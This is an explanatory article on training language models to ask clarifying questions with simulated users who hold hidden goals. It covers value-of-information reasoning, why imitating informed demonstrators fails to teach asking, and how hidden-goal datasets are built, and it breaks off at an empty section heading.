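# Training language models to ask clarifying questions with simulated users who have hidden goals

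## What is a simulated user with a hidden goal?

People who ask a language model for help usually leave something out. Someone who wants a pasta recipe may not think to mention that they are vegetarian, and someone who wants a flight to London may not say that they hate layovers. The model that receives the request, called the assistant, can guess the missing information or ask a clarifying question, which is meant to draw out that information before the assistant answers.

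Language models often guess what a user wants instead of asking. One way to teach them to ask is to have them practice with a simulated user, a program that plays the user's side of the conversation. This is usually a second language model whose instructions contain a goal that the assistant can't see. The assistant scores well when its final answer serves that hidden goal.

The hidden goal is information that determines which answer is right for this user but is missing from the first request. It may be a preference (no meat), a fact (which of two years a question refers to) or a requirement that a piece of software must meet.

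### Who sees what

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) pairs everyday requests with personas, which are short descriptions of invented people. The assistant gets only the request, while a second model gets both and answers the assistant's questions as that person would. A third model, GPT-4, takes no part in the conversation. It also gets the persona and writes a reference answer that would suit the person. A conversation counts as good if it makes the reference answer more probable as the untrained assistant's next reply. If the persona is vegetarian, for example, a question about diet would raise that probability more than a question about cutlery.

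*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to image generation. It starts with a detailed description of a photograph, removes between one and fifteen details, and has a model rewrite the rest as a short, natural request. Each party then sees the following:

| Step | Assistant | Simulated user | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
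| The request arrives | the request | the request and the full description | nothing |
| Each question and answer | the conversation so far | the conversation so far and the full description | nothing |
| The final answer | the whole conversation | nothing further | the final answer and a checklist of the missing details |

The judge is another language model. It checks the assistant's final description against a list of yes-or-no questions (is the car red?), and the score is the share of missing details that the description includes. The training algorithm uses the score to adjust the assistant after the conversation, and the score never appears in the conversation itself. Some projects don't use a judge. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) uses factual questions and measures how many words the final answer shares with the known correct answer.

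The goal has to be hidden from the assistant, which would otherwise have nothing to ask. The simulated user also has to avoid giving the full description of the goal in response to the first question, because the assistant would then learn only that any question will do. M R and colleagues therefore instruct their simulated user to answer only what the assistant asks.

### Acting on partial information

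Researchers usually describe this arrangement as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model in which an agent acts over several steps without seeing everything that determines the outcome. In Li and colleagues' version, the assistant can't see what the user really means. In one of their examples, the user asks about a company's "operating loss carryforward", and the table lists a figure for both 2018 and 2019. The assistant sees the table, the question and the conversation so far. It can think, ask the user a question or give an answer, which ends the episode.

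*IntentRL* (2026) uses the same formulation for an assistant that questions a user before a long research task. It also explicitly assumes that the user's intent stays fixed for the whole dialogue. Real people change their minds, sometimes because of the question they were asked, and *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) lets the intent change at every turn. All the training set-ups described above keep it fixed, which makes scoring much simpler.

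The problem is hard because two users with different goals can open with exactly the same words, so the assistant cannot tailor its first turn to each user's goal. Greater skill at cooking or accountancy won't help it tell them apart, and *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that in such cases the assistant has to ask. That is slightly too strong, since the assistant can guess some of the missing details. In the image experiment, the untrained assistant recovered about 15% of them without asking anything, but it would have needed another source for the rest.

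A demonstrator who can see the goal has no reason to ask about it, so they are a poor example for a learner who cannot see it. The resulting loss in performance is called the imitation gap.

### Three kinds of training

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further to reproduce example texts, by making each successive word of the example more probable. Andukuri and colleagues have the assistant hold ten conversations for each pairing of request and persona, then fine-tune it on its own questions and final answer from the best conversation, but not on the simulated user's replies.

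Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, with the better reply in each pair labeled. Some methods train the language model directly to raise the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. Others first fit a separate scoring model to the pairs, then train the language model to score higher.

Reinforcement learning needs no examples to copy. The model tries things, gets a reward for each attempt, and is trained to repeat the behaviour that earned more reward. M R and colleagues run 32 conversations on the same request, subtract the group's average score from each conversation's score, and make what the assistant wrote more or less likely according to the difference.

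Projects often combine training methods. Li and colleagues first use supervised fine-tuning on conversations that contain clarifying questions, then reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning alone, their model never asked a question in testing, whether the request was ambiguous or clear.

### What a question is worth

Decision theory had an exact account of a good question long before language models. Suppose the assistant has some belief $b$ about the user, meaning a probability $b(\theta)$ for each possible goal $\theta$, and let $U(\theta, a)$ be the score of answer $a$ for a user with goal $\theta$. The best it can expect if it answers now is

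$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, U(\theta, a).$$

If it asks question $q$ and hears reply $y$, its belief changes to $b_y$, and the best it can expect becomes $V(b_y)$. It does not know in advance which reply will come, so it averages over them. The value of the question is the difference:

$$\text{value}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q, b)\, V(b_y) \;-\; V(b).$$

A question's value is the best result the assistant can expect if it responds after hearing the user's answer, minus the best result it can expect if it responds now. Dong and colleagues, who trace this idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966), subtract a penalty for the user's time and trouble. If the best available question still has positive value, the assistant asks it. Otherwise it responds to the request.

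For example, users might ask an assistant to suggest a dinner, with half wanting a vegetarian dish and half wanting meat. The right dish scores 1, the wrong one scores 0, and a compromise dish scores 0.6 with everyone. Asking a question subtracts 0.1. If the assistant answers without asking, its best choice is the compromise, because either specialised dish would average 0.5. If it asks first, it suggests the right dish every time and scores 1, or 0.9 after the penalty. Asking therefore raises the average score by 0.4 before the penalty and 0.3 after it.

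Small changes to the numbers can change the decision. If nine users in ten are vegetarians, the vegetarian dish already averages 0.9, so a question is worth only 0.1, the same as the penalty for asking. With any larger majority, the assistant should just answer. If the split stays even but the compromise dish scores 0.95, the assistant is as uncertain about the user as before, and a question would still remove all of that uncertainty. But the question is now worth only 0.05, so the assistant should not ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) objects to the common practice of asking until uncertainty falls below some threshold because it ignores whether the answer would improve the result. Higher stakes also make a question worth more. If every score is multiplied by ten, the original question is worth 4, while the penalty for asking is still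 0.1. Dong and colleagues vary the stakes in their tests by awarding 10 points for a correct medical diagnosis and 1 for a correct guess in an animal guessing game.

The formula can undervalue questions when the assistant applies it to one question at a time. A second unknown in the dinner example, such as an allergy, could give four equally likely kinds of user, each with a different right dish. Either question alone narrows four kinds to two. A specialised dish then averages 0.5 and the compromise still gives 0.6, so the assistant would choose the compromise anyway and the question has zero value. Asking both questions raises the result from 0.6 to 1, which outweighs their combined penalty of 0.2, but an assistant that looks only one step ahead would ask neither. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, identified this failure and argued for planning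 over the whole sequence of questions.

Using the formula directly also requires numbers that the assistant isn't given. Dong and colleagues prompt the language model to estimate the probability of each candidate goal and to predict the user's replies, and they allow only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions to keep the sum manageable. They do this while the assistant is in use, without any training. M R and colleagues don't calculate the value of any individual question. Adding up the values of successive questions cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the expected result at the end of the conversation minus the expected result at the start. The assistant's questions can't affect the starting term, so rewarding the final result rewards the total value of the questions, provided the assistant makes nearly the best use of the replies.

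### Where the idea came from

Simulated users are older than today's language models. In the 1990s, engineers building telephone booking systems wanted to learn dialogue strategies from data, but the best strategy may not occur anywhere in the recorded conversations, as Schatzmann, Georgila and Young note in *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems*. A simulated user lets the system try strategies that nobody has recorded. Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed a statistical simulated user in 1997. It chose each response based only on the system's last move, and a later version still changed its goal during calls. *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000), by the same three researchers, treats dialogue design as an optimisation problem over a sequence of decisions.

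To keep a simulated user's goal from changing during a dialogue, Scheffler and Young (2001) wrote the goal down explicitly, and Pietquin (2004) made the user's responses depend on it. In *The Hidden Agenda User Simulation Model* (Schatzmann and Young, 2009), each dialogue begins with a random goal, such as finding the address and phone number of a central bar that serves beer. A dialogue system trained by reinforcement learning with this simulated user beat a hand-written system on task completion and satisfaction in a trial with 36 people. However, these simulated users exchanged coded moves and their goals were lists of slots and values, so a system could not ask them unexpected questions.

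A separate line of research studied the value of asking questions. Chajewska et al. (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, proposed a program that always asks the question with the highest value of information and stops once the expected loss from its recommendation is small enough. Boutilier (2002) formulated this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the user's preferences are the hidden state, each question carries a penalty and may receive a mistaken reply, and a decision ends the process. Current work gives assistants the same problem, but in natural language.

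Two 2022 papers used language models to write the simulated user's replies. *Evaluating Mixed-initiative Conversational Search Systems via User Simulation* (Sekulić, Aliannejadi and Crestani, 2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 to answer a search engine's clarifying questions from a written description of what the user was looking for. *CLAM* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022) used prompting alone. It made trivia questions ambiguous, for example by replacing "Alan Bean" with "he" in a question about when Bean landed on the moon. The assistant received the ambiguous question, and a second model with the original in its prompt played the user. When the researchers checked the second model's replies by hand, about 99% were correct on two of the three datasets but only 68% on the third, where it sometimes gave information that fitted both possible meanings. Both papers used the simulated user to test systems,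 not to train them.

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called GATE and tested it with real people. GPT-4 is prompted to question someone about their preferences, and then predicts that person's judgements on new cases. The cases concerned which articles they would read, which email addresses a form should accept, and when stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable. The paper treats the task as a trade-off between the user's effort and the accuracy of the predictions. Across 388 participants and several methods, the model's questions often led to better predictions than the participants' own written instructions did, for comparable or less effort. The study did not train GPT-4 on the conversations. In 2024, Andukuri and colleagues replaced the paid participants with a simulated user and trained the model that asked the questions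 on the conversations that went well.

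## Why does imitating informed answers not teach a model to ask?

Suppose someone writes training examples for the dinner assistant. Each request comes with a note on what that user eats, so the writer can name the dish the user would like best. Vegetarians get a mushroom risotto and meat eaters get a beef stew. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the assistant to reproduce these answers from the requests alone.

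The assistant does worse than one that serves everyone the compromise dish, even though every example it learns from is as good as it could be. The writer of the examples is an informed demonstrator, with notes on what each user eats, and imitating this writer fails in three ways. First, the examples contain no questions for the assistant to learn from. Second, the assistant can't see the notes, so it learns how often each dish is served rather than when to serve it. Third, after naming a dish, it acts as if it had found out what the user eats.

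### Informed demonstrators don't ask

A competent demonstrator who has the note never asks a question, because asking would lower their score by 0.1 and give them no new information. Collecting more examples from this demonstrator therefore adds no questions to the training data.

Robotics researchers ran into the same problem when they trained robots to copy planners that had the full map. *Data-driven Planning via Imitation Learning* (2017) points out that such a planner gains nothing by flipping a switch that reveals information it already has, so a robot copying it never learns to flip the switch. Copying did work in that paper's exploration tasks, because the robot was rewarded for observing its surroundings and the planner's best moves were therefore exploratory. With no limit on travel, the robot that copied those moves beat five hand-written exploration rules on six of seven kinds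 of map. In the dinner example, by contrast, finding out about the user earns the assistant reward only through the dish.

One possible fix is to have the demonstrator rate every action the assistant could take, including questions, instead of showing only the best one. *Leveraging Experience in Lazy Search* (2021) explains that a learner trained on such ratings ends up approximating a planner called QMDP. For each action, QMDP averages the score an all-knowing agent would expect in each possible world, weighted by how likely that world is. This in effect assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step, and *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) concludes that such planners have no incentive to gain information.

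In the dinner example, someone who knows the user's diet would rate the question "Do you eat meat?" at 0.9, since they would lose 0.1 for asking and then score 1 for serving the right dish. They would also rate a question about cutlery at 0.9, for the same reason. Both ratings are higher than the compromise dish's 0.6, so the assistant would ask something, but the ratings give it no reason to prefer the useful question. A reply about cutlery would leave the ratings unchanged, so the assistant would ask again.

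Something similar happens to models that reason without a user. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a small reasoning model solve maths problems with and without a correct solution in its prompt. Words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe" appeared about 180 times per answer without the solution and about nine times with it. They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers, either all written without the solution or all written with it, and tested it on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its score fell from 54.8 to 51.0 after training on the unaided answers, and to 20.2 after training on the aided ones. The aided answers were also about a sixth as long, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the damage came from the missing doubt and how much from the missing working.

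An informed teacher can also help, though. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, reports that the same extra information cut the scores of reasoning models by up to 17% but helped models trained only to follow instructions. According to the review, extra information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution.

### The assistant learns an average

Fine-tuning moves the probability of each answer towards the share of matching examples that contain it. When requests from vegetarians and meat eaters read the same, the assistant can only learn the overall shares. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove this for any learner that is flexible enough to fit the examples as well as its view allows:

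$$\pi_{\text{learner}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{demonstrator}}(s) \mid o\right].$$

Here $s$ is the full situation, including the hidden goal, and $o$ is the part the learner sees. A policy $\pi$ gives a probability for each action. In the equation, the learner's probability for each action is the demonstrator's, averaged over all the situations that look the same to the learner.

Half the users are vegetarian, so the assistant suggests risotto half the time and stew half the time, regardless of who is asking. It is right half the time and scores 0.5. The compromise dish would score 0.6, but nobody who has the note would choose it, so it doesn't appear in the examples. The assistant therefore gives it a probability of zero, and does the same for asking a question.

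The assistant also guesses less accurately than it could. If nine users in ten are vegetarians, it suggests risotto nine times in ten and stew the rest of the time, so it is right in 82% of cases. Always suggesting risotto would be right in 90%. Always giving the most probable answer would fix that, but the assistant still wouldn't suggest the compromise dish or ask the question.

The loss in reward can be much larger when wrong guesses do damage. In the four-door version of Poisoned Doors, a game from Weihs and colleagues, one door opens only with a long code and gives a reward of 1. The other three are unlocked. One hides a prize of 2, and the other two each hide a penalty of 2. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and opens that door. The learner doesn't know, so imitating the demonstrator leads it to open one of the three unlocked doors at random. Its average reward is about −0.67,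 while entering the code would give 1 every time.

Reinforcement learning after the copying may not fix this. The learner would have to unlearn its habit and then find the right code by chance, which Weihs and colleagues call practically impossible when the code is long. An assistant trained only on informed answers has a milder version of the problem, because it can't earn the reward for a good question if it never asks one. Weihs and colleagues propose a method, ADVISOR, that copies the demonstrator only when the learner could predict the demonstrator's action from what the learner sees, and learns from reward everywhere else. With this method, the dinner assistant would copy the choice of dish once the user has mentioned their diet, and would learn its opening turn from reward. ADVISOR outperformed pure copying, pure reinforcement learning and fixed combinations of the two on a range of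 tasks in grid worlds and simulated buildings.

### A guess turns into evidence

The next problem starts after the assistant has made its guess. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain it with a game in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Write $\theta$ for the box with the prize, which is equally likely to be either one, and $a$ for the box that the expert opens. Anyone who watches the expert open box 1 can then infer where the prize is. The expert is certain to open box 1 if the prize is there and never opens it otherwise, so Bayes' rule gives

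$$P(\theta = 1 \mid a = 1) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac{1}{2}}{1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0 \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = 1.$$

The same holds for box 2, so $P(\theta \mid a)$ is 1 for whichever box the expert opens and 0 for the other.

A model trained on records of the expert learns this rule, which correctly predicts what the expert will find. When the model plays instead, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. That choice becomes part of the record it reads, so it applies the same rule and predicts with certainty that the prize is in the box it picked, although the chance is still one half.

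The mistake is to treat the model's own choice as if someone who knew $\theta$ had made it. Causal inference has a notation for the difference. $P(\theta \mid do(a))$ is the probability of $\theta$ when someone sets $a$ without knowing $\theta$. The choice then carries no information about the prize. A model that picks at random is as likely to open box 1 when the prize is there as when it isn't, so the 1 and the 0 in the calculation above both become one half and cancel out:

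$$P(\theta \mid do(a)) = P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Language models are prone to this error because each word they write becomes part of the text from which they predict the next one. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The people who wrote its training text usually knew the authors they named, so the model treats the name as good evidence and continues as if Maxwell were the author. In the same way, a dinner assistant that has guessed stew might then suggest a bacon starter, because only meat eaters got stew in its examples. An assistant that treats its guess as settled also has no reason to ask about it.

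Feedback from the user should correct the error, but it may be too weak. Ortega and colleagues simulate a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out on 75% of pulls and the others on 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time.

Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it counts its own pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by six (0.6 divided by 0.1), and the missing payout divides them by three (0.75 divided by 0.25). The odds therefore double, even though the pull won nothing. If the model treats the pull as its own, only the missing payout counts, and the odds fall to a third. In three runs of twenty rounds each, the model that counted its own pulls as the expert's settled on a wrong arm twice, while the model that treated them as its own ended up on the best arm every time.

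The error shrinks when the conversation reveals a lot about the hidden goal. If the user has already asked for a vegetarian dinner, the assistant's choice of risotto adds no information beyond the request, so treating that choice as evidence does no harm. The error matters when the request is ambiguous, which is also when the assistant should ask a question.

Ortega and colleagues show that the error disappears in training where the learner acts, the demonstrator says what they would have done at that point, and the learner's own action stays in the record. A collection of finished conversations can't replace the demonstrator. If the recorded answer was risotto and the assistant says stew, the rest of that conversation no longer fits. The trainers also can't switch to another one that begins with stew, because it may come from a user with a different goal. This problem would remain even if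 the collection contained every possible conversation.

### Practice with feedback corrects mistakes but doesn't prevent them

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) work out when a learner can eventually match a demonstrator who knows something that is hidden from the learner and stays fixed throughout an episode. They compare copying recorded demonstrations with learning by practice. When practising, the learner acts for itself, and either the demonstrator says what they would have done in each situation it reaches, or the learner compares its results with the demonstrator's.

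A learner that practises can match the demonstrator's average score in the long run if it meets two main conditions. Its observations must eventually reveal the hidden fact, and its early mistakes must be repairable. A learner that copies records has no such guarantee, even when both conditions hold. The error bound for practice depends on the size of the errors late in the episode, while the bound for copying adds up every error from the start. Swamy and colleagues prove that on some problems the copying learner never recovers from its early mistakes.

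In their experiments with a five-armed machine like Ortega and colleagues', the practising learner matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The copying learner matched the expert only in some settings, and a small change in the noise could make it fail. When it failed, it chose an arm at random and kept pulling it, so it was right one time in five even after 2,000 rounds. In another test, a simulated animal had to run at a hidden target speed and could sense only whether it was going too fast or too slow. Giving the copying learner a memory of its last five steps made it worse, because it tended to repeat its previous action. The practising learner's performance did not drop sharply.

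Both conditions hold when an assistant that should have asked a question suggests stew and the user replies, "I don't eat meat." The reply reveals the hidden goal, and the only harm is one bad suggestion. The demonstrator can then show the assistant that the right response is risotto, and with practice the assistant will learn to give it.

But the assistant still guesses first. When it practises on an opening request, the demonstrator still has the note, so they still advise it to suggest a dish. The assistant therefore doesn't learn to ask a question on that turn, however much it practises.

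Swamy and colleagues' guarantee allows for this, because it concerns the average score over a very long episode. Suppose a user wants $T$ dinners and complains at once if the first is wrong. The practising assistant scores 0.5 on average for the first dinner and 1 for each of the others, or $T - 0.5$ in total. An assistant that asks first scores $T - 0.1$. The totals differ by 0.4 for any $T$, so the difference per dinner is $0.4/T$, which shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. The practising assistant therefore satisfies the guarantee without ever asking a question. But in many real conversations the user makes only one request, and the average scores then differ by the full 0.4.

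The conditions also don't always hold. Some users leave without complaining, so their goal stays hidden. Others don't find out about the layover until they are at the airport, when it is too late to fix.

### What happened when researchers tried it

Andukuri and colleagues tested informed answers in an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method to see its effect. Their usual method fine-tunes the assistant on its own final answers, which draw only on what the simulated user has told it. In the ablation, they instead used reference answers from GPT-4, which had read the persona and so could mention things that never came up in the conversation.

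This training made the reference answers slightly more probable than the usual method did, but the assistant's own answers got worse. GPT-4 compared them with the untrained model's answers and chose whichever suited the persona better. The trained assistant's win rate fell at first and then settled at 50%, no better than the untrained model, while the usual method reached 72%.

The reference answers were full of personal details that the conversations didn't supply, and a model that copies such answers learns to include personal details whether or not it has any. In one example, the simulated user plays Zara, an astrophysicist who works in the Andes, learned to sail as a child in Croatia, and wants help with a job interview. The assistant asks about her work and her free time, and the simulated user tells it about the astrophysics, the Andes and the sailing. The assistant then advises her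 on her CV "since you're a writer" and suggests that she rehearse with her pet python, Nimbus, although Zara is not a writer and has no python.

The assistant in this experiment asked a question because its training examples still contained questions. The ablation therefore shows how informed answers affect the final reply, but it doesn't test whether they stop a model from asking.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, tested a different kind of example that included questions. They started from writing tasks set by professionals in 25 fields, such as a plan for teaching maths to a class of six-year-olds. The assistant saw the objective and the background facts but not the recommended procedure or the requirements for the finished document, and it could ask a simulated user up to five questions about them. A judge scored the finished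 text by the share of those requirements it met.

To make training examples, Huang and colleagues gave a language model the whole task, including the hidden parts, and told it to write a conversation in which an assistant uncovers them. Fine-tuning on these conversations lowered the scores from 0.51 to 0.47 for GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.46 for the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B. GPT-4o without this fine-tuning wrote the final text in every case, so the drop must have come from the questions.

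These drops are small and uneven, and Huang and colleagues report a significance test only for their best model, which they trained with reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.56 to 0.62 on social science tasks but fell from 0.50 to 0.36 on technology tasks. GPT-4o scored 0.41 on the technology tasks without asking any questions, so asking the fine-tuned model's questions was worse than asking none.

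Huang and colleagues found that the Qwen model tended to ask about information already in the request, both before and after fine-tuning. The averaging problem plausibly explains this. Someone who can see the answer while writing a question can ask about a detail that nothing in the request suggests. A model trained to imitate that question sees only the request and has no basis for choosing that detail, so it asks questions that would fit almost any task. For the maths plan, fine-tuned GPT-4o asked about the teacher's learning goals, although the request already contained the curriculum. The untrained GPT-4o had asked much the same question.

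### Which demonstrations do teach asking

Imitation goes wrong when the demonstrator bases a choice on information that the learner can't get from the conversation so far. The choice may be an answer, a personal detail in an answer or, probably, the topic of a question. If the conversation alone would justify the choice, copying it can teach a model to ask.

Weihs and colleagues found direct support for this in a navigation game where the learner could see only a short distance. They trained it with several teachers that could each see a different distance, and it did best with those whose view was closest to its own. A teacher that can't see the goal has to search for it, which shows the learner how to search.

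People who lack information provide the same kind of example. Huang and colleagues took transcripts of real meetings in universities, companies and public bodies, where people asked questions because they didn't know the answers, and used the turns containing questions for preference training. GPT-4o then scored 0.57, compared with 0.51 untrained and 0.47 after fine-tuning on the invented conversations. The comparison changes both the training method and the source of the questions, so it can't separate their effects, but it shows that human questions can teach a model something useful even when they come from a different setting.

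A demonstrator can also know the answer and act as if they didn't. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, use shopping scenes in which a customer asks about "that jacket" and several jackets fit. Their demonstrator is a program that is given the intended jacket but doesn't use this information to determine whether to ask. It keeps asking about brand, price or position until the replies rule out every jacket but one. The learner has the same list of jackets and the same replies, so it can work out when to ask and when to answer. Two thirds of the real training scenes needed no question and few needed more than one, so the researchers added 18,600 synthetic scenes that needed between one and three. They then started all their reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model.

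Fine-tuning on machine-written questions can also succeed. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), it raised a measure of word overlap with reference texts from 0.40 to 0.68. Overlap is weaker evidence than a better final result, but the gain is large enough to rule out the general claim that fine-tuning can't teach a model to ask questions. Trainers can also choose examples by the results of asking each question. According to M R and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues preferred the question whose answer best helped to recover each simulated user's meaning.

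The learner can also produce suitable examples itself, because its actions can't depend on information it never had. Douglas and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their outcomes stops it from treating its guesses as evidence. In Andukuri and colleagues' usual method, the assistant likewise trains only on questions and answers that it wrote.

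Even good demonstrations leave out the penalty for asking a question. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) uses fine-tuning to give a model the ability to ask, but notes that this doesn't optimise whether a question is necessary or how to ask efficiently. Khebour and Krishnaswamy make the same point about their own demonstrator. Fine-tuning treats an unnecessary question and a wrong answer alike, as mismatches with the example. In their game, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and each question loses 0.1. With two jackets left, guessing averages 0 points, while asking one decisive question and then answering earns 0.9. If the penalty for a question were 1.5, asking would score −0.5 and guessing would be better, but a model that had copied this demonstrator would still ask.

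## How are the hidden goals and the simulated users made?

Training an assistant on the results of its own questions requires a record of what the user wanted. Logs of real conversations rarely provide one, because they record what people typed and not what they would have said if asked. Researchers therefore start from something that already contains the goal, such as a finished description or a grader's checklist, and hide part of it from the assistant.

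### Invented people

Andukuri and colleagues took 550 requests from a public collection of everyday prompts and had GPT-4 write 110 personas. They split both into two training groups, each with 250 requests and 50 personas, and a test group with 50 requests and 10 personas. Pairing every request with every persona in the same group gives 25,500 combinations. Each training request comes from 50 different personas, so the assistant can't do well by learning one good answer to it.

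The personas are colourful because GPT-4 was told to create characters who could appear in a story with a complex plot. June, for example, runs a struggling bistro in Brooklyn and has a cat called Monet. These details are of little use when the request is about the pros and cons of leasing a car, so the simulated user has to invent the relevant ones.

The persona for Zara, the astrophysicist preparing for a job interview, has the same problem because it doesn't mention a job application. In one sample conversation the simulated user was applying to lead a team at a private institution, and in another it was open to several kinds of employer. GPT-4 wrote the reference answer from the persona alone, so it can't include either job, but it does include Zara's sailing and some mysterious letters she has received. Scoring conversations against this answer may therefore reward a question about her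 hobbies more than one about the job.

### Finished descriptions with parts removed

M R and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from a goal that someone has already written out in full. They use DOCCI, a collection of photographs with long descriptions by human annotators. A language model splits each description into details that state one fact each. It gives each detail a weight between 0 and 1 for how much the picture would change if that detail were different, and writes a yes-or-no question to check for it later. The researchers drop any description with fewer than 20 details, which removes 1,521 of the original 2,000.

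A program then picks how many details to hide, with every number from 1 to 15 equally likely, and draws them one at a time. The chance of drawing a detail is proportional to its weight, so important details are hidden more often. Finally, a language model rewrites the remaining details as a request of one to three sentences, without hinting at anything on the list of hidden details.

One of the photographs shows a road sign. Its description yields 22 details, of which the program hides eight. The resulting request asks for a view looking up at a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a tall dark pole, with two birds on a light pole in the corner. These are five of the eight hidden details:

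| Hidden detail | Weight | Check question |
|---|---|---|
| The sign shows a black horse and buggy | 0.9 | Is there a black horse and buggy on the sign? |
| The horse and buggy face right | 0.7 | Are the horse and buggy facing the right? |
| The sky is blue | 0.7 | Is the background a blue sky? |
| The sign is weathered | 0.6 | Is the caution sign weathered? |
| There is a tree | 0.5 | Is a tree present in the scene? |

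After the conversation, the judge receives each check question and the assistant's final description. It answers yes only if the description states the fact or clearly implies it, so a missing detail counts as wrong. The training score counts all hidden details equally, whatever their weights.

Some of these details are much harder to discover than others. An assistant could guess the blue sky, but it is unlikely to guess the horse and buggy, and it has no reason to ask which way the horse is facing until it knows there is a horse.

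This method makes it possible to check exactly which details the assistant recovered, but the requests may leave out different details than people would. Someone who wanted this picture would probably mention the horse and buggy before the birds, whereas the program is most likely to remove the most important details.

Huang and colleagues take their writing tasks from DOLOMITES, a set of 519 templates by 266 professionals. They always hide the recommended procedure and the requirements for the finished document, instead of choosing gaps at random, because users rarely spell these two parts out. In the maths plan for six-year-olds, the hidden requirements were step-by-step teaching, pop-up quizzes and problem-solving tasks for pupils of different levels.

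This assumes the user is an expert who could explain the procedure but hasn't. Someone who asks for help because they don't know how to plan a maths course couldn't answer such questions. A sensible question may also be about something the template's author never wrote down. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic scoring doesn't evaluate such questions properly, and they had people rate the questions separately.

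*IntentRL* starts with 50 detailed research requests from a benchmark that grades reports against a rubric, a list of qualities a good report should have. GPT-4.1 shortens each request, and the conditions it removes become hidden goals called "shallow" intents. The other hidden goals, called "deep" intents, come from the rubric. They are requirements that depend on what the reader cares about and that searching can't settle.

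Another model turns these intents into a branching set of multiple-choice questions, some of which arise only after a particular answer. For a report on how certain firms use AI, the assistant might ask whether the user cares more about the firms' market offerings or their internal strategy. If the user chooses internal strategy, the assistant then asks them to choose between strategic direction and staff development. The different paths through the questions produce 371 sets of intents from the 50 requests, or about seven users per request.

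This is an easy way to create simulated users who open with the same words but want different things. But a language model proposed many of the alternatives, so some of them may be goals no real user has had. The deep intents also rest on the assumption that users want what the people who wrote the rubric wanted.

### Questions that people answered differently

The ambiguity can also come from real disagreement. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) uses NQ-Open, a dataset of real Google searches for which up to five annotators each picked an answer from Wikipedia. It also uses AmbigQA, in which annotators marked some of the same searches as ambiguous and added answers for the other meanings.

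Each distinct answer becomes one simulated user. If the search is "where were the olympic games held in greece", one user expects Olympia and another expects Athens. The assistant should ask whether they mean the ancient or the modern Games. Its question has to work for both users, so it scores well only if their replies lead to different answers. In the AmbigQA test set, 788 of the 1,960 questions have a single answer, so an assistant that always asks for clarification will often do so unnecessarily.

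But people can give different answers even when they understand the question the same way. For the weight of a 2004 Chevy Cavalier, NQ-Open lists one answer in kilograms and another in pounds. Its annotators named both Ray Charles and Jamie Foxx when asked who sings in the background of "Gold Digger", while AmbigQA labels the question unambiguous and accepts only Foxx.

Zhang and colleagues made some of their training data without annotators, by sampling possible answers from a language model and having GPT-4 write a question to tell them apart. With this method, a wrong answer can be mistaken for a sign that the question has a second meaning. In one example, the search query was about whether the Red Army or the White Army won, and the sampled answers included both. GPT-4 wrote a clarifying question about whether the user meant the Russian Civil War or a specific battle, and matched the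 White Army to the battle. The Red Army won the war, so the second meaning probably exists only because the sampled answer was wrong.

### Goals from real conversations

Some hidden goals come from real people's chat logs. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) used GPT-4o to summarise, without specific details, what the user wanted in each of 384,336 conversations between people and ChatGPT. The researchers then trained a model to write the user's messages from these summaries. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) extracts goals in a similar way. In one of its examples, the user wants to understand how quantum mechanics challenges Einstein's determinism and what different scientists think about it.

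A summary like this gives a simulated user a realistic reason to talk, but it is too vague to score an answer against. It also can't include anything the person never typed, which may be what a good question would have brought out.

People can also write the incomplete requests and the missing information. For *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that carry out errands using online services, annotators wrote requests that lacked something the assistant would need, such as the new time of a family dinner. The 199 multi-turn validation tasks have 268 missing details in total, typically one per task, whereas M R and colleagues hide about eight on average.

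### Rules for the simulated user

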